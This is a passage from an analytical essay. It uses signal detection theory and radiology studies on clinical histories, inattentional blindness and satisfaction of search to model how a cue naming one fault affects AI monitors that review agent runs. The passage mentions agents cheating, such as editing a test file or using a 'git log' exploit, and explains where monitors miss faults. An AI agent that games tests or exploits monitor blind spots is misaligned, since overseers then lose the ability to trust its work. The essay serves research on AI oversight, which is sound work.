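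A reader can avoid most of this loss by giving the named fault more weight without ignoring the others. For each channel, the ideal reader calculates how many times more probable the score is with a fault than without one. For a score of x and a fault of strength 3, that ratio is e^(3x − 4.5). The reader multiplies each ratio by the probability of that channel's fault and flags the item if the sum is high enough. A simpler rule, which does nearly as well, is to flag the item if any one weighted ratio is high enough. This amounts to setting a lower score threshold for likelier faults, where the thresholds for two faults differ by ln(ratio of their probabilities) / 3.

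For example, if there are ten possible faults and the cue is right half the time, the named fault has a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.056, so the named fault is nine times as likely as any other. The gap between their thresholds is ln(9) / 3, or 0.73. Keeping false alarms at 5% then gives a threshold of 2.00 for the named fault and 2.73 for each of the others. The table shows the simpler rule for this cue and for one that is right 80% of the time.

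| How the reader uses the cue | Threshold for the named fault | Threshold for the others | Hit rate, valid cue | Hit rate, misdirected cue | Cue helps if right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 2.57 | 2.57 | 0.68 | 0.68 | n/a |
| Weights it as 50% reliable | 2.00 | 2.73 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 26% |
| Weights it as 80% reliable | 1.78 | 2.98 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 42% |
| Checks only the named fault | 1.64 | none | 0.91 | 0.05 | 73% |

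When the cue is right half the time, the exclusive reader catches 48% of faults, fewer than the 68% it would catch with no cue. The reader that weights the cue as 50% reliable catches 73%. It loses 6 or 7 points of the benefit from a valid cue but still catches most of the faults outside the cue. A reader that correctly weights the cue by its true reliability can't do worse on average than one without a cue.

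People seem to use location cues in this way. In *The footprints of visual attention in the Posner cueing paradigm*, Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey (2002) had four volunteers judge whether either of two blurred spots had a slight increase in contrast, after a location cue that was right 80% of the time. Hit rates were 0.82 to 0.89 when the cue was right and 0.65 to 0.73 when it was wrong, while false-alarm rates were 0.19 to 0.27. If the volunteers had watched only the cued side, their hit rate after a wrong cue would have been no higher than their false-alarm rate.

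Eckstein and colleagues also checked whether the cue changed what people were looking for. Every image contained random visual noise, so they averaged the noise from trials where a volunteer reported an increase that wasn't there, which showed the random patterns that fooled that person. The shape of this average did not differ significantly between the cued and uncued sides, but it was stronger on the cued side. This is the expected result if the cue changed how much weight people gave each side rather than how well they saw it. *Comparison of two weighted integration models for the cueing task* (2003) reached a similar conclusion with three observers over a wide range of signal strengths. A weighted sum of likelihoods fitted best, and the results ruled out a model in which people watch one side at a time and switch between them.

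Monitors seldom get a figure for a cue's reliability, and asking whether the agent used one particular exploit gives them no reason to report anything else. A prompt could state the reliability and ask for other faults, but a language model might still give the cue the wrong weight, as Laubrock's models often did with stated base rates.

### Where a language model may differ

The model assumes that all faults are equally visible. In practice, uncertainty about what to look for makes a blatant fault only a little harder to detect. If a fault adds 5 to its channel instead of 3, the reader still catches it 87% of the time with a thousand possibilities to consider. A fault that adds only 1.5 is hard to find even with a cue, and having ten possibilities to consider cuts its hit rate from 44% to 18%. The benefit of a valid cue measured on one set of faults may therefore not carry over to an easier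 or harder set.

Channels may not be independent either. An unexpected network request might make a monitor suspect both a copied answer and a leaked password, so the two scores would rise together by chance. Noise then has fewer separate chances to cause a false alarm, and the monitor behaves as if its list were shorter. The effective list can also be longer than the real one. Swensson and Judy discuss an earlier experiment in which one of three listeners did worse than the model predicted for eight possible tones, as if listening for more than eight. Nobody can count a language model's channels directly. If the number is inferred from performance, as Tanner did, any other weakness, such as losing track of a long text, would look like extra uncertainty.

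A monitor can read the same run many times. According to *Signal detection under multiple observations*, an ideal observer's d' grows with the square root of the number of looks at a known signal. It grows faster at first if the signal is unknown but the same on every look, like a fault in a fixed text. In the model, averaging each channel over four readings with independent noise doubles the fault's strength relative to the noise. With a thousand possible faults, that would raise the hit rate from 23% to 98%.

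Repeated readings by one language model are unlikely to be that independent, because the text and the model's misconceptions are the same every time. If half the noise variance is common to all readings, adding more readings cannot raise the hit rate above about 66%. The readings also have to be averaged channel by channel. Flagging an item whenever any of four independent readings flags it would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 19%.

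Another option is to run the monitor ten times, each time with a cue for a different fault, so that one cue is always valid. But if each run has a 5% false-alarm rate and the runs are independent, 40% of clean items get at least one flag. Bringing that share back to 5% requires a threshold of 2.57 in every run, which gives the same 68% hit rate as one uncued reading. Separate runs do better only if the monitor gathers stronger evidence about a fault when it checks for nothing else.

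That is possible, since a cue can do more than shorten the list. Eskew and colleagues asked people to detect a faint coloured disc on a yellow field. When a flash of brightness gave the disc a sharp outline, people needed only about half as much colour to detect it. The outline also showed where and when to look, but Eskew and colleagues concluded that reduced uncertainty did not explain the benefit. If it had, and the threshold in each channel stayed the same, correcting for guessing with the formula (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate) should have removed most of the benefit, but the benefit remained. A monitor told which fault to check might likewise gain more than the model predicts, for example by tracing one variable through a program instead of skimming the code.

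The assumption most likely to be false is that the monitor has a channel for every fault. If it has no concept of a fault, and the fault doesn't resemble anything else it checks for, its hit rate in the model equals the false-alarm rate of 5%. Rereading doesn't help, because there is no score to average. A description of the fault can create the missing channel, and the hit rate could then rise from 5% to as much as 91%. This may be what happened when Opus 4.6 read the description of the `git log` exploit. If so, the table of hit rates understates the value of that cue, because even the row for a thousand possible faults assumes that the monitor has a channel for the right one.

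## What clinical histories do to radiologists' accuracy

The channel model predicts how a cue should affect an ideal reader. Radiology has measurements of how cues affect human experts, because a request for a scan usually comes with a written cue, the clinical history. It can include the patient's symptoms, past illnesses, a suspected diagnosis and the referring doctor's question. It may suggest what the abnormality is ("suspected pneumonia"), where it is ("pain in the left heel") or how likely it is ("mother had breast cancer").

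### Reading the same images twice

In the standard experiment, the same readers interpret the same images twice, once with the history and once without it. The University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms radiologists less accurate in detecting breast cancer* (1996) describes how Joann Elmore and colleagues used this design for mammograms (breast X-rays). Ten radiologists read mammograms from 100 women twice, five months apart. For half the women, they had the detailed history the first time and only the woman's age the second time. For the other half, the order was reversed. The radiologists did not know that the mammograms were repeated or what the researchers were measuring.

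Alternating the order matters because readers who always see the images without a history first may do better the second time from practice. Memory of particular images may be a smaller problem. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, describe a test in which eight radiologists read difficult mammograms, some of which they had already interpreted in the clinic. They did about equally well on the old and new ones, and seven of the eight did not remember seeing any of the old ones.

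*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, most of which had readers interpret the same images twice. The studies were of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9 on a standard checklist, and only one had a control group.

### How much the hit rate rises

Three of the studies reported both hit rate and specificity, the share of clean images that readers correctly leave unflagged. Hit rates rose in all three.

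Clinical histories raised detection most in Doubilet and Herman's 1981 experiment, which used seven chest X-rays containing eight subtle abnormalities. Readers found 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated and 84% when it suggested the abnormality. In 2002, Mullins and colleagues found that radiologists detected 38% of strokes on CT scans when the request did not mention stroke and 52% when it did. In 2014, Sarwar and colleagues had seven readers look for subtle fractures in 226 foot X-rays. Adding a picture that marked where the patient felt pain raised the share of fractures they found from 67% to 73%.

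Two of these comparisons may overstate how much a relevant history helps. Doubilet and Herman's baseline was an unrelated history rather than a neutral one, so part of the 46-point gap may come from the unrelated history misdirecting readers. Mullins and colleagues compared different patients rather than repeat readings of the same scans. Doctors may be more likely to write "stroke" on the request when the symptoms are severe, and severe strokes may be easier to see.

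Specificity rose from 93% to 94% in the foot study and from 89% to 96% in the stroke study, but either change could easily be due to chance. Doubilet and Herman found no improvement. Their readers reported nine abnormalities that were not there, all suggested by the history. The readers seem to have lowered their threshold only for whatever the history suggested, as the ideal reader does for a named fault. If they had become less cautious in general, they would have made other kinds of false alarm too.

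Two newer studies used the standard design. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022) had three radiologists read CT scans from 64 cancer patients and 20 people without active cancer. The histories left out any suspected diagnosis, so they were weaker cues than many real requests. With the histories, the hit rate for original tumours rose from 73% to 83%. The rise from 48% to 60% for metastases spread through the blood was not statistically significant.

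The least experienced of the three, a trainee with one year of practice, gained the most on these metastases, going from 31% to 63%. The radiologist with 15 years of experience stayed at 56%. But each read scans from only 16 patients with such metastases, so even the trainee's gain could be chance. All three also read the scans with the history second, at least three months later, when the trainee had more training.

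In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* (Hernanz-Lobo, Gómez-Valverde and colleagues, 2025), three experts reread chest X-rays from 75 children in Spain, this time with some clinical information. Their hit rate rose from 38.9% to 50.0%, and their false-alarm rate fell from 12.1% to 3.0%. One expert's hit rate fell from 57% to 50%, but that expert's false-alarm rate fell further, from 24% to 6%.

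The published rates are enough to calculate d' for four of these studies. These values are approximate because they pool all the readers in each study.

| What readers looked for | Hit rate, without and with the cue | False-alarm rate, without and with the cue | d', without and with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot fractures | 67%, 73% | 7%, 6% | 1.92, 2.17 |
| Strokes on CT | 38%, 52% | 11%, 4% | 0.92, 1.80 |
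| Original tumours | 73%, 83% | 8%, 2% | 1.99, 3.10 |
| Blood-borne metastases | 48%, 60% | 7%, 8% | 1.43, 1.68 |
| Childhood tuberculosis | 39%, 50% | 12%, 3% | 0.89, 1.88 |

In all five rows, hits rose while false alarms fell or barely changed, which suggests better discrimination. The size of the improvement is much less certain. For example, the d' of 3.10 for original tumours depends on a fall in false alarms from five to one in 60 readings.

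Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In *Radiology reporting* (2018), Brady describes a 1997 study by Tudor in which five experienced radiologists read ordinary X-rays with and without the clinical history, five months apart. Their accuracy rose only from 77% to 80% with the history. Brady suggests that people may overestimate the harm from missing clinical information. In a 1990 study by Cooperstein and colleagues, a general history made no significant difference when five readers interpreted 247 chest X-rays with and without it.

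More specific cues seem to help more, at least with subtle injuries. In 1992, Rickett and colleagues gave seven readers 50 X-rays of injured limbs, first with a vague description such as "injured hand" and then with the exact site of the symptoms. Accuracy rose from 72% to 80%, and every reader missed fewer injuries. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues tested cues about what to look for by giving six readers tentative diagnoses for 44 chest X-rays. The cues improved detection of complex lesions but not of simple nodules. One explanation is that radiologists already look for nodules on every chest X-ray, so a reminder adds little. In the channel model, a cue likewise helps most when it rules out many other possibilities.

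*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted the same tests twice. Accuracy improved overall, and no study found a significant loss. The gain was smaller in the ten studies with real histories than in the six with made-up histories. A made-up history can fit the abnormality better than a busy doctor's note, so the studies with real histories are the better guide to everyday practice. A later review of 22 studies, reported in Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, found that performance improved in 15, did not change significantly in six and fell in one.

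### Histories that mislead

Clinical histories can improve accuracy on average while reducing it in cases where the history is wrong, because most histories are at least roughly right. In 2000, Leslie and colleagues had radiologists write 100 reports on 50 CT scans, then gave them the original requests. The radiologists changed 19 reports, and most of the changes improved accuracy. But in five cases the request contained incorrect clinical information, and in three of those the reports became less accurate. Five cases are too few to estimate how often a wrong history makes a report worse.

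Elmore and colleagues classed a history as "alerting" if it mentioned a symptom, such as a lump, or a family history of breast cancer, and as "non-alerting" if it mentioned neither. Alerting histories led the radiologists to recommend more tests for women without cancer, and non-alerting histories falsely reassured them about women with it. The University of Washington quotes Elmore as saying radiologists were "much less accurate" with the history, but also describes the effect as "small but significant".

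These errors come from the two combinations in which the history is misleading, so they do not show on their own that histories do more harm than good. An alerting history may also prompt tests for women who do have cancer, and a non-alerting one may spare healthy women unnecessary tests. Whether the threshold moved too far depends on the balance of benefits and harms across all four combinations.

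Elmore's team also showed five of the cases a third time with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed an earlier diagnosis and one changed an earlier recommendation about a biopsy. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since radiologists sometimes interpret the same image differently when they reread it. A third reading with the true history would have shown how many changes to expect from inconsistency alone.

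Two other experiments changed the history while keeping the image the same. In 1993, Babcook and colleagues gave four readers ambiguous chest X-rays of children, with a history that either suggested a lung infection called bronchiolitis or did not. On X-rays that were in fact normal, the suggestive history led readers to report significantly more signs of disease. Castillo and colleagues list this study among those in which histories improved accuracy, but their own table shows more false positives and slightly worse overall performance. In a 2007 study by Bytzer, 129 people at a medical conference diagnosed images from stomach examinations without knowing they were in a study. Two of the cases were identical except for misleading background information, and only 23% of participants gave both the same diagnosis.

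A history can also be accurate but leave out something important. Aubin and colleagues had six radiologists report on neck scans in which the arteries running through the spine were abnormal. When the request gave only symptoms, none of the reports described the abnormality. When the request included a question about these arteries and a definition of what would count as abnormal, all of them did. Cohen and Ellett found a similar pattern in children's X-rays taken after a doctor inserted a feeding tube. The report gave the position of the tube's tip in 134 of the 141 cases in which it was requested, but in only 4 of the 13 in which it was not.

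A finding may be missing from a report even though the radiologist saw it. The tip of a feeding tube, for example, is usually visible, but a radiologist may leave it out because nobody asked about it. People can also fail to notice something unexpected while they look for something else. A test that counts only reported findings would treat both cases as misses.

### Expecting disease to be common or rare

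Some information affects only how likely a radiologist thinks disease is. The other images in a batch can have this effect, called context bias. In 1996, Egglin and Feinstein tested it with six radiologists who looked for blood clots in X-rays of the lung arteries. According to Boone and colleagues, the hit rate rose from 60% to 75% when the share of abnormal cases in the batch rose from 20% to 60%. Nobody told the radiologists how common clots would be, so they had to pick it up from the cases. The other cases contain no direct evidence about the next image, so the most likely explanation is that the radiologists lowered their threshold for reporting a clot. However, the study used only 24 cases, and the hit rate can't confirm this explanation without a false-alarm rate.

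Psychologists have reported a similar effect in other kinds of search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The radiology evidence is less consistent. Gur and colleagues had 14 readers interpret chest images while varying the share with a particular abnormality between 2% and 28%, and found no significant change in accuracy. Readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when it was rare, the opposite of a simple expectation effect. Even 28% is well below the levels used in many radiology studies, so the experiment could have missed an effect that appears only when disease is common.

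Reed and colleagues instead told radiologists how common disease was. They showed 22 radiologists a set of 30 chest X-rays, half of which contained a lung nodule, and said before each reading that 9, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal. When the radiologists expected more disease, they looked at more points in each image and took longer, but their ROC results changed little, so the extra looking evidently did not improve discrimination much. ROC results cannot show whether the radiologists also lowered their threshold for calling an image abnormal.

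*Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* describes an experiment with less direct cues. Ten radiologists read the same 47 chest X-rays, ten of which showed a single nodule, once labelled as films from patients with a previous cancer and once as films from visa applicants, who would usually be healthy. The median false-alarm rate was 46% under the cancer label and 30% under the visa label, and eight of the ten radiologists raised more false alarms under the cancer label. The median share of nodules they located correctly was 70% under the cancer label and 65% under the visa label, a difference that could easily be chance. The cancer label mostly lowered the radiologists' threshold for reporting a nodule, which is expensive if each false alarm leads to more tests.

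The same experiment included readings with no history, which complicates this conclusion. In another group of ten radiologists, the median false-alarm rate was 46% with the cancer label and 53% with no history. In a third group, it was 49% both with the visa label and with no history. Neither label produced a rate significantly different from that with no history, so it is unclear whether the cancer label made readers more suspicious or the visa label made them less so.

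### Evidence contained in the history itself

The main objection to the standard experiment is that a history is itself evidence about the patient. A lump makes cancer more likely whatever the mammogram shows, so a radiologist who sees the same things in the image with and without the history can still give more accurate answers with it. Better discrimination in the final diagnosis therefore does not mean that the radiologist saw more in the image.

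Signal detection theory gives the size of this effect. Suppose the image and the history provide independent evidence with bell curves of equal width. The best possible combination has:

d' combined = √(d' image² + d' history²)

If an image gives a d' of 1.28, the same as the uncued monitor's in the earlier example, and a history would give a d' of 1 by itself, the two together give 1.62. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this raises the hit rate from 50% to 63%, although the radiologist's perception of the image has not changed. Most of the hit-rate gains in the table of radiology results are no larger.

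The childhood tuberculosis study is especially open to this objection. The extra information was the child's age, symptoms and contact with someone who had tuberculosis. The researchers had excluded any child with fever or respiratory symptoms from the healthy comparison group. Another comparison group had been infected with tuberculosis but, by definition, had no symptoms. An expert who learned that a child was well could therefore rule out the disease without looking at the X-ray. Symptoms and contact were also among the criteria for diagnosing tuberculosis in children whose laboratory tests had not confirmed it, so the history helped to define the correct answer. The doubling of d' may therefore come largely from the history itself and little from better reading of the images.

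One way to separate the two effects is to combine the history with both readings before comparing them. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) did this in a study of women with breast symptoms, whose ultrasound scans radiologists read with or without an earlier mammogram. In a simple comparison, the area under the ROC curve was 4.6% higher when radiologists had the mammogram. The researchers then combined the mammogram result with each ultrasound reading, using simple rules or a statistical model. Both combined results included the mammogram's evidence, so any remaining difference had to come from how knowing the mammogram result changed the reading of the ultrasound. The differences were much smaller, which meant that most of the apparent improvement had come from the mammogram itself.

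This comparison can also reveal harm. If radiologists give a history too much weight, their reading may be less useful to a doctor who already knows the history than a reading made without it. The doctor may then count the same symptom twice, once directly and once through the report.

Researchers can also remove the evidence from the history by pairing suggestive histories equally often with normal and abnormal images. Any improvement in d' must then come from how readers examine the image, because the history cannot help them guess the answer. Asking readers to mark the abnormality also helps, because a guess based on symptoms will rarely mark the right spot unless the history gives the location.

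A third approach is to vary when readers get the history. In 1994, Berbaum and colleagues had nine readers interpret 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children under three conditions. The area under the ROC curve was 0.675 with no history, 0.693 when the history came after the reader had viewed the image, and 0.745 when it came before. The history was the same either way, but the gain was significant only when readers had it before they looked. This is the best evidence in Castillo and colleagues' review that a history can change how radiologists search an image as well as what they conclude from it. It is not conclusive, because readers who had already formed an opinion may have been reluctant to revise it. The results also suggest a drawback to Elmore's advice to form a first impression before reading the history. Following that advice would protect against a misleading history but might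 give up some of the benefit of a good one.

The same objection applies to an AI monitor only if its cue differs from run to run. A standing instruction that describes the `git log` exploit is identical for faulty and clean runs, so it contains no evidence about any particular run. If d' rises with such an instruction, the monitor must be making better use of the runs' contents. A note that "this agent changed a test file" is more like a patient's history, because it would be evidence of cheating even if the monitor never read the run. An evaluator can accidentally create the same problem by attaching a description of an exploit only to the runs that contain it. A monitor could then score perfectly by flagging every run that has a description.

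## What people miss while looking for something else

A history that suggests pneumonia can help a radiologist find pneumonia, but it may also make them miss a tumour. Most experiments on clinical histories measured how well readers found the abnormality the history suggested, so they could not detect this harm. Other researchers have studied it under the names inattentional blindness and satisfaction of search.

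Inattentional blindness means failing to notice or report something visible because attention is on another task. In the best-known demonstration, which Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999, people watched a video of a ball game and counted the passes between teammates. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the middle of the game.

A radiologist who finds one abnormality in an X-ray, such as a fracture, becomes less likely to find another. This effect is called "satisfaction of search", after a 1960s theory that radiologists feel satisfied after the first find and stop looking. Many psychologists now prefer the term "subsequent search miss" because it doesn't assume a cause. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) also uses the newer term.

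Inattentional blindness comes from the assigned task, so it can happen before the reader has found anything. Satisfaction of search comes from the first find, so it requires at least two abnormalities, or one abnormality and a false alarm. Wolfe, Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, note that satisfaction of search also differs in that the missed item is usually the same kind of thing as the first, such as a second fracture, and the reader was looking for it.

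If a radiologist looking for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer) finds one and misses a large mass in the breast, the cause could be the narrow search task, the first find or both. To identify the cause, a researcher would need some scans with only the mass and others with both the mass and a nodule. The task contributes if, on scans with only the mass, readers looking only for nodules miss it more often than readers looking for any abnormality. The first find contributes if readers looking for any abnormality miss the mass more often when the scan also contains a nodule.

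### Unexpected objects

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in five lung CT scans, each a stack of cross-sections through the chest. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, and neither did any of 25 people without medical training. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 radiologists had looked straight at the gorilla. According to Wu and Wolfe's *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019), the radiologists who missed it spent nearly six seconds on the cross-sections that contained it, but only about a third of a second looking at the gorilla.

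What people miss depends partly on what they are looking for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones. They noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed when they tracked the white shapes. A cue that names the wrong fault may therefore do less harm when the actual fault resembles the named one.

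Whether people miss something also depends on where it is. In a 2015 study by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation. Some counted the movements of two instruments, while others just watched. Only 3 of the 39 people who counted noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. But about nine in ten people in both groups noticed a stray suture in the centre.

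### Missed findings that matter to a patient

In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues replaced the gorilla with a real disease. They asked 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, to mark every lung nodule at least 3 millimetres wide in a series of chest CT scans. The last scan came from a patient who also had swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. When asked about the scan afterwards, 33 radiologists (66%) reported no signs of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) reported no signs of swollen lymph nodes. The lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, where the radiologists were looking for nodules, while the breast mass was outside it.

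Another 30 radiologists read the same scan online, but their task was to tick all that applied from a list of possible findings: lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, and no major findings. Only one missed the breast mass and three missed the lymph nodes. Nobody reported either in a normal scan.

Williams and colleagues describe the search with the list as broader, but the list named the breast mass, so it was closer to a valid cue than to a neutral request to report any problem. The study therefore compared a misdirected cue (34% hit rate) with a valid one (97%). Without a neutral condition, we can't tell how much of the 63-point gap came from the harm of looking for nodules and how much from the help of the list. The two groups were also different people using different screens.

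The list may also have caused false alarms. Fourteen of the 30 radiologists ticked pneumonia, which is not among the abnormalities Williams and colleagues describe in the scan.

This scan is a borderline case because it contained 11 nodules as well as the breast mass. With the list, 29 of the 30 radiologists reported nodules and 29 reported the mass, so finding nodules does not by itself make people miss a mass this large. The nodule task is therefore the more likely cause of the original misses. But the list also reminded readers to check for a mass after they had found the nodules, so it could have prevented satisfaction of search too. Testing the nodule task on a scan with the mass and no nodules would settle whether the task alone causes the misses.

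A cue to look in one place doesn't always make people miss what is elsewhere. In a later study by Williams's group, which Hults and colleagues review, radiologists read abdominal scans of people they believed were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the organ for donation more thoroughly, but the number of abnormalities they found in the two organs did not differ significantly. They found only 44% of the abnormalities overall, so they missed enough for a difference to show. The cue may not have affected detection because the radiologists were told to report any region of concern, whereas the instructions in the breast-mass study mentioned only nodules.

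Evidence from hospitals is harder to interpret. Hults and colleagues mention a patient whom 12 eye specialists examined after a referral to rule out malignant melanoma. The specialists correctly decided that a dark spot on the white of the eye was a piece of metal from an old injury. But 11 of the 12 did not notice that the iris of that eye had turned darker than the other one, a sign that iron from the metal was poisoning the eye. The referral may have fixed their attention on the spot, or they may have stopped looking once they found the metal, which is called satisfaction of search. No comparison group examined the patient without the question about melanoma.

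Hults and colleagues also describe a study that compared routine and instructed readings of MRI scans from 60 patients with bleeding in the brain and a particular kind of lesion. Radiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 patients (35%). Two radiologists told to look for this kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients (8%). The instruction was a valid cue, and the routine reading was close to a neutral condition. However, the bleeding gave the routine readers an obvious first find, and they may have seen some of the lesions without reporting them. We also can't tell from the hit rates whether the instruction improved discrimination or only lowered the threshold.

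### Written reports and data

The experiment closest to a monitor's work used text. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that did not belong. For 46 doctors it was a normal eye examination result in the middle of a passage about bones, and for the other 44 it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. Ten of the 46 (22%) mentioned the eye result, while 33 of the 44 (75%) mentioned the television line.

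The difference suggests that a misplaced sentence is much easier to overlook when it sounds like the text around it. But the doctors were asked to describe abnormalities, and healthy eyes are not an abnormality. Some doctors may have noticed the sentence and seen no reason to mention it, and Kates and colleagues did not ask them directly about it. The instructions also didn't name another fault to look for, so the result is better evidence of how hard uncued detection is than of the harm from a misdirected cue.

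In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) made up a dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people and asked students to analyse it. One group had only to report their conclusions. The other also had three hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women took a different number of steps on average. A graph of steps against body mass index formed a picture of a gorilla. Yanai and Lercher report in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that students without hypotheses were "almost five times more likely" to observe it.

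Both groups had the open task of analysing the data, so adding an open request to specific questions may not be enough to prevent this kind of miss. The cause is less certain, because a student can compare two averages or calculate a correlation without drawing a graph. Some students with hypotheses may never have plotted the data, in which case they missed the gorilla because their method could not reveal it, not because they overlooked it. Critics in *The data-hypothesis relationship* also objected that finding an irrelevant gorilla is not much like scientific discovery. A real but unexpected relationship between the variables would have been a better test.

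### Missing a second abnormality

To measure satisfaction of search, Berbaum and colleagues took chest X-rays that each contained a real abnormality and added an artificial nodule to half of them. The nodule was easier to see than the abnormality, and readers missed the abnormality more often when the nodule was present.

A radiologist may miss a faint fracture next to an obvious one simply because it is faint, so it is essential to compare how often radiologists miss the same fracture when it appears alone. In *Great expectations*, a study of how instructions affect visual search, two groups found both targets about equally often, in 56% and 53% of the displays that had two. But one group's detection rate fell further than the other's between single targets and second targets.

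Reviews of errors in hospitals usually lack this comparison. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes an analysis of 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre. The analysis attributed 22% of the errors to satisfaction of search. Another 42% were failures to report a visible abnormality, and 7% were failures to report one outside the area of interest. A record can show that a radiologist reported one abnormality and missed another, but not whether the radiologist would have found the missed one on its own. Some of the 22% may therefore fit the description of satisfaction of search but have had other causes.

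Satisfaction of search is especially harmful when the first find is a false alarm, because the radiologist then reports a harmless spot and misses the cancer. A mark that detection software puts on an image might distract a radiologist in the same way.

### Why a first find might cause a miss

The original explanation for these misses is that people stop searching too early. Berbaum and colleagues seemed to rule this out when they found that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with an added nodule as on those without it. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Berbaum's group used CT scans. When a scan contained an added nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the cross-sections around it and 12 seconds less on the others. The total hardly changed, so similar totals can hide a shorter search of the rest of the scan.

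Hollingworth and colleagues then ran their own test of early stopping. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and made three versions of each scene, with an easy face, a hard face or both. Sixty volunteers and a smaller group of working radiologists searched the scenes, with an average of 30 seconds for each. Both groups found the hard face less often when the easy one was also present. This effect was largest in the people who stopped soonest after finding the easy face. The time limit may have encouraged early stopping, although radiologists work under time pressure too. The link between stopping early and missing faces is also a correlation across people, so it doesn't show that early stopping caused every miss.

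A second explanation, called perceptual set, is that finding one target makes people look for similar ones. The first find would then act as a cue, which would mislead people if the next target looked different. Adamo and colleagues review simulated baggage searches with close to 100 possible targets. People missed fewer second targets when the two targets were the same colour or from the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when they were identical. People still missed some identical targets, so perceptual set can't be the whole explanation.

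The third explanation is that the first find uses up attention and working memory, leaving less for the rest of the search. When researchers removed the first target after people found it, people missed fewer second targets. In another experiment, the search ended at the first find, and the same display reappeared later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as they found one that had always been alone. Clutter around a second target made people miss it more often, but clutter around a single target made no difference.

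Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of the three explanations accounts for all the results. The newer forest experiment suggests that early stopping matters more than they judged. The causes may vary with the task, since a reader with 30 seconds per image has more reason to stop early than one with no time limit.

### Abnormalities that readers look at but don't report

Eye tracking can show whether a reader ever looked at a missed abnormality. Harold Kundel and colleagues divided misses into three types. In a search error, the reader never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the reader looks briefly and moves on. In a decision error, the reader looks for a long time or several times but still doesn't report it. Wu and Wolfe report that, among the second abnormalities readers missed in one of Berbaum's chest X-ray studies, 58% were decision errors, 35% were recognition errors,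 and very few were search errors.

The proportions of each type of error differ between tasks. In some abdominal examinations, readers missed second abnormalities mostly because they did not look in the right place. When people without medical training searched for the letter T among Ls, search errors were the most common type, at 38%.

A decision error could mean that the reader saw the abnormality but had a higher threshold for reporting it after the first find. But a high share of decision errors is not unique to satisfaction of search, since Kundel's group found that they made up 45% of misses when clinicians simply looked for lung nodules. A long look can also mean that the reader examined the spot carefully but could not tell what it was, which would be a problem with discrimination.

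False-alarm rates can distinguish a higher threshold from lower sensitivity. Suppose the uncued monitor's hit rate for further faults falls from 50% to 31% after a first find. If only its threshold rose, its false-alarm rate would also fall, from 10% to about 4%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, its sensitivity (d') has fallen from 1.28 to 0.78.

In later chest X-ray research by Berbaum's group, adding a nodule made radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities, but not clearly worse at distinguishing them from normal anatomy. This suggests that the radiologists raised their threshold for reporting. If so, "missing" is a misleading word for some of these errors, because the reader had enough evidence to report the abnormality but decided not to. Eye-tracking results vary a lot, so this may not apply to every kind of image.

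### Objections to the gorilla experiments

Radiologists have objected that gorillas are a poor substitute for the unexpected findings they meet at work, as Wu and Wolfe acknowledge. A radiologist looking for pneumonia knows that a lung can also contain cancer, but has no reason to consider a gorilla. The breast-mass study partly answers this objection, since two-thirds of the radiologists missed a real and serious disease.

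In another search task designed by Wolfe's group, people without medical training looked for three specific pictures and, at the same time, for anything from three broad categories, such as animals, hats or fruit. They found the specific pictures easily but missed more than 30% of the items from the categories. This is not inattentional blindness, because they had been told to look for those items. The result may be a better guide to what happens when a reviewer is told to look for one exact fault and for anything else of a general kind.

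A related objection is that a radiologist has no duty to report a gorilla. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) put a gorilla into one of the prints in a fingerprint-matching task. It was largely irrelevant to the match, and professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. Robson and Tangen see this as a likely sign of expertise, because experts filter out information they don't need, and on that view the miss is not an error.

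The argument is weaker for a breast mass, because radiologists are usually expected to report important findings whatever the reason for the scan. Doctors disagree, however, about how to handle minor findings, many of which need no treatment and cause unnecessary worry. Whether a miss counts as a failure therefore depends on the reader's job, which experimenters should define before they start.

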